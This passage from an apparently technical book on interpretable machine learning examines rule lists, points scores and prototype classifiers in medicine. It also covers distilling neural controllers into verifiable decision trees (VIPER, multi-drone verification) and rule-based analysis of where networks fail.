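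The guarantee does not extend to small changes in pixel values. When an attack could change each brightness value by one step on a scale of 255, the classifier was right at most 49% of the time. This upper limit fell to 23% at two steps, 2% at four and zero at eight. A change of eight steps is about 3% of the full range and hard for a person to notice. These changes altered the answer even for photographs with a certificate, so they must have moved those photographs further in LPIPS distance than the certificate allowed. A distance measure can match human judgement well on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures altered to exploit it.

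The prototypes are also harder to inspect, because training places them directly in the embedding, where nearly all points correspond to no image.

An engineer using a camera to monitor a flare stack at a chemical plant would want to know whether sensor noise of two brightness steps could change the classifier's output. An LPIPS certificate can't establish this without a proven limit on how much the LPIPS network can amplify pixel changes, which again requires a bound on *L*.

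## Rules and prototypes in medical decisions

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned if-then rules from patient records, including the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

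Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, the slides for a talk, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, and 20% would die at home. The records contain only the 6% death rate, so a program that learns from them will rate these patients as safe to send home. The example reactor had the same problem. Hot runs in its logs ended well because operators had throttled them by hand.

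### How the rule came to light

The rules were less readable than the story suggests. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on data from 14,199 patients at 78 hospitals. The rule learner produced 738 candidate rules, then a second program selected some of them. The final models had between 90 and 427 rules, far too many to take in at once.

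If some of the rules that applied to a patient predicted death and others survival, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the prediction with the larger total. An asthmatic patient with very low blood pressure might therefore still count as high risk. To find out how the asthma rule affected the prediction for a particular patient, a reader would have to look at every other rule that applied. But a doctor could see that the asthma rule was wrong without looking at the others, because it was short and contradicted something every doctor knows.

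Neural networks were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one set of pneumonia records, the neural network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which computes risk from a weighted sum of the findings. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

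The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get more aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned this would recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

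Choosing the readable model seems to have sacrificed little accuracy on these records. Cooper and colleagues had each method pick the patients most likely to survive, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and counted how many died. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that proving logistic regression better or worse than another method would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the method and on how many patients it had to pick.

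People could also have suspected the problem from how the data were collected, without reading the rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) points out that its records covered only patients in hospital. A model learned from them predicts who will survive in hospital, and using it to send people home assumes that those patients would do just as well there. Reading the rules identified a group of patients for whom this assumption was false, which is much harder to ignore than a general warning.

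### What the rules did not show

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a different kind of readable model using data from the same 14,199 patients. For each of 46 findings, such as age or heart rate, a graph shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from the risk. Ten more graphs cover pairs of findings, and the model adds up all these amounts. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests.

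The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. It learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, says that nobody noticed this in the 1990s because the old rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The speaker believes the old neural network had learned these patterns, but this is a guess because nobody could read the network.

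A readable model can therefore reveal a problem in the data only if the model uses the problematic pattern. If the 1990s researchers had deleted the asthma rule and declared the data clean, they would have missed at least two similar problems.

The graphs also showed that the recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database stored a zero both for a normal result and for a result missing from the medical record, so a test that nobody ran looks the same as a normal one. One of the printed rules predicts death if systolic blood pressure is below 60. Read literally, it would also apply to every patient whose normal pressure was stored as zero. The program presumably treated zeros separately, but a reader can't tell that from the rule.

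Correcting a pattern is also harder than finding it. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert can't estimate the size of that increase from the records, because they contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the graph may not remove all of the error, since wheezing is another of the 46 findings and many people with asthma wheeze.

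### Choosing which mistakes to make

Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered at home. CORELS, the optimal rule-list method, counts both kinds of error equally by default. Ambrosino and colleagues instead had their program select rules to minimise a total penalty, and reran it with different penalties for a missed death relative to an unnecessary "high risk" label. The table shows some results for 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died.

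| Relative cost of a missed death | Share of patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 of 4,305 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 of 2,926 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 of 1,521 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 of 287 | 16.9% |

The most accurate set of rules was useless because it classified nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low risk. A set of rules met this target when missing a death was weighted 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary admission. It misclassified more than half of all patients, but nearly all of its errors were unnecessary admissions.

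Fifteen deaths are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a count of 15 would not be surprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.6%. Anyone who picks a row from this table also uses the test patients to choose the model, so the chosen rules need another test on new patients.

### A rule list for strokes

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, tested Bayesian Rule Lists, the method that samples probable lists, on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. Doctors commonly estimate the stroke risk with the CHADS₂ score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or a similar event.

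The researchers took 12,586 patients from insurance claims in Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. In the year after the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, 1,786 of them (14%) had a stroke. The possible inputs were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. After dropping rare combinations and allowing at most two inputs per condition, the program had about 2,200 candidate conditions. From one of its five training sets, it learned this list:

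| Rule | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| If paralysis of one side of the body and age over 60 | 58.9% |
| Else if cerebrovascular disorder (usually an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Else if transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Else if a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Else if altered consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% |
| Else if age 70 or under | 4.6% |
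| Else | 8.7% |

Its lists had an average AUC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.677 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a newer score with three more risk factors. Random forests reached 0.774, so a list of seven lines lost little accuracy. Averaging over all the sampled lists did as well as random forests, but the result was not interpretable.

Reading the list can reveal questionable estimates that its AUC doesn't show. For a patient whose only relevant condition is paralysis of one side, the estimated risk is 4.6% at age 60 and 58.9% at 61. This gap exists because the program could split ages only at 50, 60, 70 and 80. In practice, most patients with this paralysis probably also have a cerebrovascular disorder on record, which would put their estimated risk at 47.8% at either age, but a doctor using the list would still want to know about the gap.

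The 14% stroke rate among the Medicaid patients is also surprisingly high. In the study that calibrated the newer score, even patients with seven of its nine points had an estimated risk of only 9.6%. The Medicaid patients may be sicker, but some claims for follow-up care after an old stroke may also have been counted as new strokes. In that case, the list would partly predict who returns for treatment. Comparing a sample of claims with the patients' medical notes could show whether this happened.

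The comparison with CHADS₂ may be unfair because, as with the asthma rule, treatment can change the outcome being predicted. Doctors use stroke scores to decide who should take drugs that prevent clots. If these drugs worked, some patients avoided a stroke because their high scores led to treatment, which makes CHADS₂ look less accurate than it is. The new list had not influenced anyone's treatment, so its measured accuracy was not lowered in this way.

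Letham and colleagues had about seven times as many patients as the original CHADS₂ study. They say they used over 6,000 times as much data because they multiply the number of patients by the number of inputs. More importantly, all the test patients came from the same insurance records as the training patients, so the results don't show how their rule list would perform in another health system or whether it would prevent any strokes.

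### Points instead of an order

Unlike a rule list, a points system such as CHADS₂ counts every finding. CHADS₂ gives one point to a 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation and no other illness, and three points to a 78-year-old who also has high blood pressure and diabetes. The stroke list gives both patients a stroke risk of 8.7%, because it includes neither blood pressure nor diabetes.

A learning program can also choose the points, as in 2HELPS2B, a score that Aaron Struck, Brandon Westover and colleagues published in 2017. It uses a hospital patient's history and a recording of the brain's electrical activity (an EEG) to estimate the chance that the patient will have a seizure. Many seizures in very sick patients cause no visible movement, so doctors can detect them only through long EEG monitoring, which is expensive. The program learned the score from 5,427 monitoring sessions at three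 American hospitals.

The score uses six yes/no findings. Five of them, such as an earlier seizure, add one point each, and the sixth, a pattern of brief rhythmic bursts, adds two. The risk is about 5% at zero points, 12% at one, 27% at two and 50% at three, and it exceeds 95% at six or seven.

Six yes/no findings have only 64 combinations, so a person could print the score's estimated risk for every possible patient on two pages. It is also easy to see that an extra finding can never lower the estimate, since no finding has negative points. In the stroke list, an extra finding can lower it. A patient over 60 with altered consciousness has an estimated risk of 16.0%, but if the patient also has a narrowed carotid artery, the fourth rule applies first and the estimate falls to 15.8%. The difference is trivial here but might not be in another list.

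In 2020, Struck and colleagues tested the score at several hospitals, on records of patients whose data had not been used to build it. They also found that an hour of monitoring is enough for patients with zero points, while those with one point need 12 hours and those with two or more need at least 24. This evidence is stronger than the stroke study's because it comes from new patients, but the researchers again worked from existing records. A trial that assigned some patients to monitoring by score and others to usual care would show whether shorter monitoring misses seizures that matter.

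### A prototype classifier for adrenal tumours

EURINE-ACT went further by enrolling patients before they were diagnosed. Doctors often find a lump on an adrenal gland while scanning someone for another reason. Nearly all these lumps are harmless, but a few are an aggressive cancer. The study evaluated a test that measures steroids in urine and classifies the results with GMLVQ, the prototype method that learns its own distance measure. The test had performed well in 2011 on 147 patients with known diagnoses, but 45 of them had cancer, a much higher share than doctors see in ordinary practice.

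Irina Bancos, Wiebke Arlt and colleagues reported the larger study in 2020. Of 2,017 patients with newly found adrenal masses at 14 hospitals, 98 had the cancer. Of the patients the urine test classed as high risk, 34.6% had it. The figure is low because the cancer is rare. There were about 20 patients without it for every patient with it, so even a small rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct detections.

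The researchers therefore put the prototype classifier inside a rule. A patient counts as high risk only if the tumour is at least 4 cm wide, its density on a CT scan is above 20 units, and the urine test indicates high risk. Of the 106 patients who met all three conditions, 81 (76.4%) had the cancer. Size alone had flagged 488 patients, 96 of whom had cancer. The combined rule cuts false alarms from 392 to 25, but it misses 17 cancers instead of two. Most of the missed patients should fall in a middle group that meets two of the three conditions, which doctors can investigate further.

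EURINE-ACT chose the density limit of 20 after comparing it with 10 on these same patients, so the combined figure may be slightly optimistic. The study measured how well the test identifies cancer. It did not compare patients whose doctors had the result with patients whose doctors didn't, so it can't show whether the test spares people unnecessary operations or helps them live longer.

An auditor can easily check the outer rule and the weight that the learned distance gives each steroid. Judging whether those weights make medical sense takes a specialist in steroid chemistry. A family doctor would probably have to treat the urine result as one more laboratory number.

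### Prototype networks for medical images

A network that classifies medical scans can rely on the wrong part of the image. Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images*, cite research on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. If the positive images come from some hospitals and the negative ones from others, a network can learn to distinguish the hospitals instead of detecting the disease.

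IAIA-BL, which Alina Barnett, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, tries to prevent this in mammograms. It builds on ProtoPNet, the network that compares image patches. Its prototypes show the edges of breast lumps, since radiologists consider spiky edges a sign of cancer. The network classifies the edge, then uses that classification to estimate the risk of cancer. Radiologists marked the relevant area in a small share of the training images, and training penalised the network for responding elsewhere. The dataset contained 1,136 images from 484 patients at one American medical centre. Radiologists' judgement shaped the prototypes during training, but that does not show whether independent radiologists would find the explanations helpful.

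In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on breast masses, then asked an expert radiologist how good the prototypes were, whether the network matched them to clinically valid areas, and whether the explanations as a whole were relevant. He concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's viewpoint. This is encouraging, but specialists often disagree about mammograms, and consulting one radiologist doesn't measure that disagreement. Agreement also doesn't prove that the network used what the radiologist saw, because a match can depend on pixels outside the marked patch.

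Vasconcellos and colleagues' method, ExPIC, works with whole images and builds on xDNN, the classifier that chooses prototypes by density. Ordinary training pulls all the images of a class towards a single point, which Jia and colleagues blame for prototype collapse. ExPIC retrains the network so that each class can keep several clusters, and takes its prototypes from those clusters.

On four sets of medical images, the method's best result was 95.01% accuracy with 43 prototypes. The paper reports a reduction of up to 98.38% in the number of prototypes, which would mean that an earlier method had needed about 2,650. A doctor could look through 43 images in an hour and spot a wrong label or a poor scan. But accuracy and the number of prototypes don't measure whether a doctor would agree that a new scan resembles the prototype it was matched to. A whole image also doesn't show which part of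 it matters, so a prototype with a hospital's marking in the corner could match other images from that hospital because of the marking, without anyone noticing.

### Prototypes made of test results

In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) adapted the idea of patches to patient records. Their network, MEDIC, divides the values of each laboratory test into three ranges and selects small groups of findings. Like ProtoPNet, it compares embeddings with prototypes and finally replaces each prototype with a real example, here a group of findings from one patient. A prototype can then be written in words, such as "bilirubin between 0.79 and 3.43, no enlarged liver, no spider veins".

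The results are about as good as those of other methods. The measure in the table combines the accuracy on each class, so a model can't score well by ignoring rare classes.

| Dataset | Patients | Decision tree | Best other method | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis | 312 | 0.656 | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 158 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.737 |

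The smallest class in the cirrhosis data has only 19 patients, so a lead of 0.005 is not meaningful. An ordinary decision tree scores only slightly lower on all three datasets.

The prototypes are in words, so a reader can check them and find several problems. The paper lists 14 unique prototypes for cirrhosis, but the fifth and eighth are identical as printed. Five of the 14 use N_Days, which in this public dataset counts the days from a patient's registration until death, a transplant or the end of the study. A doctor can't know that number when making a prediction, and a low value hints that the patient died. Any of the methods in the comparison could have exploited N_Days, but a reader can see the mistake in MEDIC's prototypes.

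Karolczak and Stefanowski also show how MEDIC classifies one patient, for whom it predicts death. They list the five most similar prototypes. Checking each one against the patient's test results gives the following counts.

| Similarity | Findings in the prototype | Findings the patient shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.864 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.846 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.834 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.824 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.798 | 8 | 4 |

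(The first count would be 4 if a limit of 366 in that prototype is a misprint for 3,668, the value that appears elsewhere.)

All five prototypes describe a patient without an enlarged liver, but this patient has one. Another prototype on the list shares two of its three findings with the patient but isn't among the five. The network compares embeddings, and two groups of findings can have similar embeddings even if few of the findings agree. The prototypes therefore don't work like rules, although they look like them, and a doctor who took "no enlarged liver" as a reason for the prediction would be wrong about the patient's liver.

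No doctors evaluated these explanations. Karolczak and Stefanowski leave studies with doctors to future work, though doctors might well have noticed the liver problem quickly.

### Rules that adjust treatment by themselves

All these systems advise a doctor. A few others act on the patient directly, and the best-known ones use rules that experts wrote.

SmartCare/PS, which the German company Dräger sells for its ventilators, gradually reduces how much the machine helps a patient breathe. Doctors and computer scientists in France developed its rules in the 1990s from the way specialists do this by hand. Every few minutes, the program checks the patient's breathing rate, the amount of air moved by each breath and the amount of carbon dioxide breathed out. If a typical adult takes 15 to 30 breaths a minute and the other two readings are acceptable, the program classifies the patient as comfortable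 and tries a lower pressure. If the patient starts to breathe too fast, it raises the pressure again. Once the patient has stayed comfortable at a low pressure for long enough, it alerts the staff that the patient may be ready to breathe alone, and they make the final decision.

Two randomised trials of the program had different results. François Lellouche and colleagues (2006) assigned 144 patients in five European hospitals to the program or to usual care. The median time to wean a patient off the ventilator was three days with the program and five without. Louise Rose and colleagues (2008) found no significant benefit among 102 patients in an Australian intensive care unit, where experienced nurses were already adjusting the ventilators closely. The program may help mostly where staff have less time. Only a trial, among these kinds of evidence, measures the effect on patients, and it does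 so relative to the care that a particular hospital gives.

Expert rules also help to control insulin pumps. MD-Logic, developed by Moshe Phillip and colleagues in Israel, uses fuzzy rules based on how doctors treat diabetes to adjust the insulin dose according to glucose readings from a sensor. In a 2013 trial, 56 young people at diabetes camps spent one night with the system and another with an ordinary sensor and pump. Their glucose fell below 63 mg/dl on 7 occasions with the system and 22 without it. Medtronic later combined parts of this technology with a PID controller in its MiniMed 780G pump, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2023.

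Such a loop is harder to prove safe than one that controls a tank. An engineer can verify that the program never sets a pressure or a dose outside fixed limits, because that depends only on the rules. Calculating the patient's reachable states would require equations for how the body responds, and these vary between people and change with a meal or an infection.

Researchers have also used machine learning to produce rules for choosing treatments, mostly in computer experiments. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) evolves sets of rules much as genetic programming evolves equations. A rule can compare two measurements or refer to an earlier reading. Some of the rules prescribe treatments to prevent heart failure and to manage diabetes, and these performed about as well as neural networks trained on the same data. Reading the rules also helped the researchers spot possible biases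 in the diabetes results. An auditor would notice at once if a rule depended on a patient's race, for instance, and could ask whether there was a medical reason for it.

Learning to prescribe is harder than learning to predict, because a patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received. To score a rule that recommends a different treatment, a program must estimate what would have happened under that treatment. An estimate learned from the pneumonia records would predict good outcomes for asthmatic patients, so the best-scoring rules could recommend sending them home to save money.

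## Copying a neural network into rules to inspect it

Suppose a neural network already runs the example reactor well, but nobody can interpret it. Engineers can record its actions in many states and train a rule list or a tree to reproduce them, a process called distillation. How useful it is to audit the copy depends on what the engineers do next.

If engineers switch the network off and let the copy run the reactor, whatever an auditor learns or proves about the copy is true of the system that moves the valves. If the network stays in charge, the audit doesn't cover the running system. An auditor might prove that the copy never keeps the reactor running above 200 °C, while the network still keeps it running at 210 °C in some state where the two differ. Engineers can also learn rules that only predict the network's failures, such as "the network is often wrong if the pressure is below 3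 bar". Operators then know when to distrust the network, but nobody has inspected how it computes its outputs.

### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER, the 2018 method for copying a network into a tree, is meant for replacement. The obvious approach would be to run the network, record its actions and train a tree on them. But the recordings contain only states that the network reaches. Once the tree makes a small mistake, the plant may enter a state that the network would have avoided, and the tree has no example of what to do there. Recordings of human pilots have the same gap. A pilot can't easily label thousands of extra states, but a network can, so VIPER works in rounds:

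1. Run the network and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Give each state a weight according to how much a mistake there could cost, and draw a training set in which heavier states appear more often.
3. Train a tree on this set with CART.
4. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches, and ask the network what it would have done in each.
5. Add these examples to the earlier ones and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

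*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* defines the weight of a state *s* as

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network chooses every action from *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the first action is *a* and the network chooses every later one. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action. If *V*(*s*) is 100 in some reactor state and the worst action would reduce the total to 98, the weight is 2. A state where the worst action would reduce it from 100 to 10 has a weight of 90 and appears 45 times as often in the training set.

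The weights make the trees much smaller than those produced by DAGGER, an older algorithm that uses the same rounds without weights. The table shows how many nodes each method needed to reach a given score in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Score | VIPER | DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Winning the last point took six times as many nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't give the best trade-off between size and performance. A person can follow one path through a tree of 769 nodes but can't take in the whole tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore counts deep VIPER trees as explainable but not interpretable by Lipton's test. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes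 and still scored about 4% below the network. The main benefit of trees this large is that a computer can verify them.

### What the proofs found

For Pong, the developers measured how far a state could move without changing the tree's action. This took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. It checked a different network from the one VIPER copied, because the copied network reads the game's screen. The tree reads a few numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, which another program must first extract from the image. A proof about the tree would not cover errors in that program.

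VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trial games of a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The developers then tried to prove that the tree never loses. They used a solver to check whether the ball, starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen, always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each new position, so the tree can play forever.

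The solver found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not lose from that position, so the fault came from the copying. The developers added one test at the top of the tree with a safer action for such cases, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. They found that a slightly longer paddle would also have fixed the problem. They could not say whether the network loses from some other position.

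Engineers found a fault in the tree and proved that their repair removed it, which is useful if the plant runs the tree. If the plant keeps the network instead, the counterexample is a false alarm and the proof covers a system that isn't in use.

A copy can also inherit faults. For the cart and pole, the developers wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. The network and its tree both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the score rewarded only staying upright. The developers got a provably stable tree by instead copying a classical controller related to LQR. The proof covers starting states within 0.03 of the target in every variable and uses an approximation of the physics.

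### Why 99% agreement is not enough

Developers usually report fidelity, the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same output as the original network. Even high fidelity leaves many disagreements in a control loop. If fidelity is 99% per step and disagreements are independent, the chance that a run of 200 steps contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real disagreements tend to cluster in difficult states, so more runs may have none, but the remaining runs then have more disagreements on average.

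Fidelity also counts every disagreement equally. If the reactor network shuts the reactor down in 1% of states, a copy that never shuts it down has a fidelity of 99%. The VIPER paper gives a more extreme example, a corridor with a large reward that the network reaches. One simple policy agrees with the network at every step except the one where it should turn to collect the reward, so it earns nothing. Another disagrees at nearly every step but earns almost as much as the network, because it goes to a slightly smaller reward at the other end.

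Low fidelity can be equally misleading. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to reach the top right corner of a grid. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. If the network picks between them roughly at random, a rule such as "go up" disagrees with it about half the time in those cells but performs just as well. The method therefore accepts any of the equally good actions as correct, which leads to fewer rules. It then runs the rules in the environment and refines them where performance suffers, because a wrong action may be disastrous in one state and have no noticeable effect in another.

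### Verifying copies of a team of drones

Networks that act as a team are harder to verify because the number of joint states grows exponentially with team size. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER's training to such teams. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) then verified decision-tree copies of a team's networks in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. In their simulation, five drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other short coded messages. They copied each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests.

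The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only the drones' raw observations. The improvement came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target.

A model checker then calculated the probability of various events over 200 steps. The full team was too large to model, so the checker analyzed drones in pairs, using statistics from 1,000 simulated runs to represent the rest of the team. It then added up the pairs' collision probabilities. The trees met 16 of 18 required properties, including all five concerning safety. The two they did not meet were finding all the targets often enough and dividing up the work as required.

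Farooq and Iqbal tested whether these results also held for the networks by running the networks in 10,000 simulated missions. They report both the earlier result and the simulation result for six properties.

| Property | Required | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping a minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
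| Finding at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Finding all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Capturing a target together | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

On the three safety properties, the figures for the trees and networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points (less than 0.6, according to the abstract). The networks did slightly better than the trees in every row, so the calculation was slightly conservative. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was close enough to make a collision likely, which may explain the close match in the safety figures.

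This is good evidence about the networks, but it isn't a proof. A proof would have to limit how much the disagreements could matter. A copy and its original behave identically until they first disagree. If they disagree with probability *ε* at each step, the chance of any disagreement in *H* steps is at most *Hε*, whether or not the disagreements are independent. The network's collision probability is therefore at most

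0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

or 420%, which is no limit at all. Farooq and Iqbal call this bound vacuous. By the same formula, proving a collision risk under 1% would take a fidelity of at least 99.9965%, or one disagreement in about 29,000 decisions.

Even perfect agreement on a sample doesn't prove that a copy always matches the network. If the two agreed on all of 20,000 random test decisions, the true disagreement rate could still plausibly be 0.015%, in which case up to 3% of 200-step runs would contain a disagreement. The figures also apply only to missions that start from random positions. Drones that all take off from one corner would reach different states, where the copy might match the network less often.

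The calculation for the trees also has gaps. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that their statistics for the other drones are conservative. For a team of seven, they estimate that errors in these statistics could add as much as 1.68 percentage points to the collision risk. They write that the total would stay well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to their estimate of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. The simulated missions ran the networks directly, so they would be equally good evidence without the trees. The trees do add something to inspect, and Farooq and Iqbal suggest reading only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

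### Checking a network without a copy

The network itself can sometimes be verified. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this for a network that decides how many blood platelets a blood bank should order each day. Ordering too few endangers patients, and ordering too many wastes donations because platelets last only about five days.

The stock of each age, the day of the week and the pending order are all whole numbers, so the model has finitely many states. Starting from one state, the program runs the network to get its order, adds every state that the day's uncertain demand could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. This produces a smaller model containing every state the system can reach under the network's orders. It has 5,209 states, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. The model checker Storm, which dtControl also uses, then calculates exact probabilities for the smaller model.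 This method checks the network itself, so the results don't depend on how faithfully a set of rules copies it.

Under the network's control, platelets have a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, or about 100 days at two steps per day. The probability of completely filling the storage is about 1.1%. In roughly half of the stockouts, the stock falls from at least five units (each representing four real ones) to zero in a single day, so a warning at low stock would come too late. The program can also test changes. Replacing every order of 14 units with one of 6 barely changed either risk.

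Gross also calculated the lowest stockout risk that any policy could achieve in this model, which is about 3 in 10 billion. The network's risk is about 90 million times higher. Verification therefore showed that the network was far from the best possible policy, even though its habits seemed sensible. Since the full model was small enough to solve exactly, a blood bank could have used the best policy directly, perhaps after simplifying it into a tree. Gross argues that checking only the states a network reaches will still work on models that are too big to solve.

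The method needs a finite model, and the model here uses demand figures from a single Dutch blood bank. For a plant with continuous measurements, the counterpart is reachability analysis on the network itself, which can take much longer and, like the first method, does not make the network readable.

### Rules for where a network fails

Engineers who keep a network often want to know under what conditions it fails. For an image network, they usually look through hundreds of misclassified pictures for common features. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) automated this inspection for networks that monitor people in cars.

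Their program, SEDE, groups real images on which the network failed, according to which parts of the network were most active. For each group, it uses a simulator to generate similar images, some that cause a failure and some that barely avoid one. The simulator's settings for each image are known, so an ordinary rule learner can find which settings lead to failure. One example concerns the position of a person's head:

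1. If the head is turned more than 50.34°, the network fails.
2. Else if it is turned less than 13.34°, the network is correct.
3. Else if it is tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30°, the network fails.
4. Else if it is tilted at most 60°, the network is correct.
5. Else the network fails.

Engineers can use such a list to estimate how often drivers hold their heads that way, which they need for a risk assessment. This list, too, needs careful reading. Rule 3 has no effect, because rule 5 would give the same answer in every case rule 3 covers. Angles in the opposite direction are negative, so rule 2 implies that the network copes with a head turned 80° the other way, which seems unlikely. Each list covers only one group of failures, so "correct" probably means only that this kind of failure is absent.

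In the regions the rules identified, the network's accuracy fell by up to 80%. Retraining on extra simulated images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. But SEDE starts from failures that testers have already seen, and it can describe them only in terms of the simulator's settings. If the simulator can't produce reflections on a driver's glasses, the rules can't include them. The rules also can't easily serve as a switch in a moving car, because they require measurements such as the angle of the driver's head, which is the sort of task the network was meant to do.

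### Short rules on top of a large network

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, apply prototypes and rules to a foundation model trained on images of the digestive tract. They leave the network unchanged and replace only the classifier that normally follows it.

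The network divides each image into 196 patches and turns each patch into 384 numbers. A program groups the patches of each class and takes the centre of each group as a prototype. It then describes a new patch by whether its similarity to each prototype is low, medium or high. A typical rule classifies a patch as abnormal if it is highly similar to one abnormal prototype and not very similar to one particular normal prototype. The image is classified as abnormal if at least half of its patches are.

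On images from a swallowed capsule camera, this gave 35 rules with at most six conditions each, which a doctor could read in a few minutes. The rules had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for less readable classifiers that used the same network. On a second collection of images, the rules and the other classifiers all reached 0.99.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis report that the rules reproduce their classifier's decisions exactly, so fidelity isn't a problem. But the rules use similarities between embeddings, so, as with other deep prototype classifiers, a "highly similar" rating may not match what a person sees. Some abnormal prototypes for the capsule images may also show nothing wrong, because every patch of an abnormal image was labelled abnormal in training, including patches of healthy tissue. A doctor might spot this quickly, but Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave evaluation with clinicians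 to future work.

They also used the rules to examine artificial medical images. Real images of polyps had 124 abnormal patches on average, while images from one generator had 85. One prototype that matched 10% of the patches in real polyps matched none in the artificial ones. A developer can see from that prototype what kind of tissue the generator fails to produce, which they could not learn from a single quality score.

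### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

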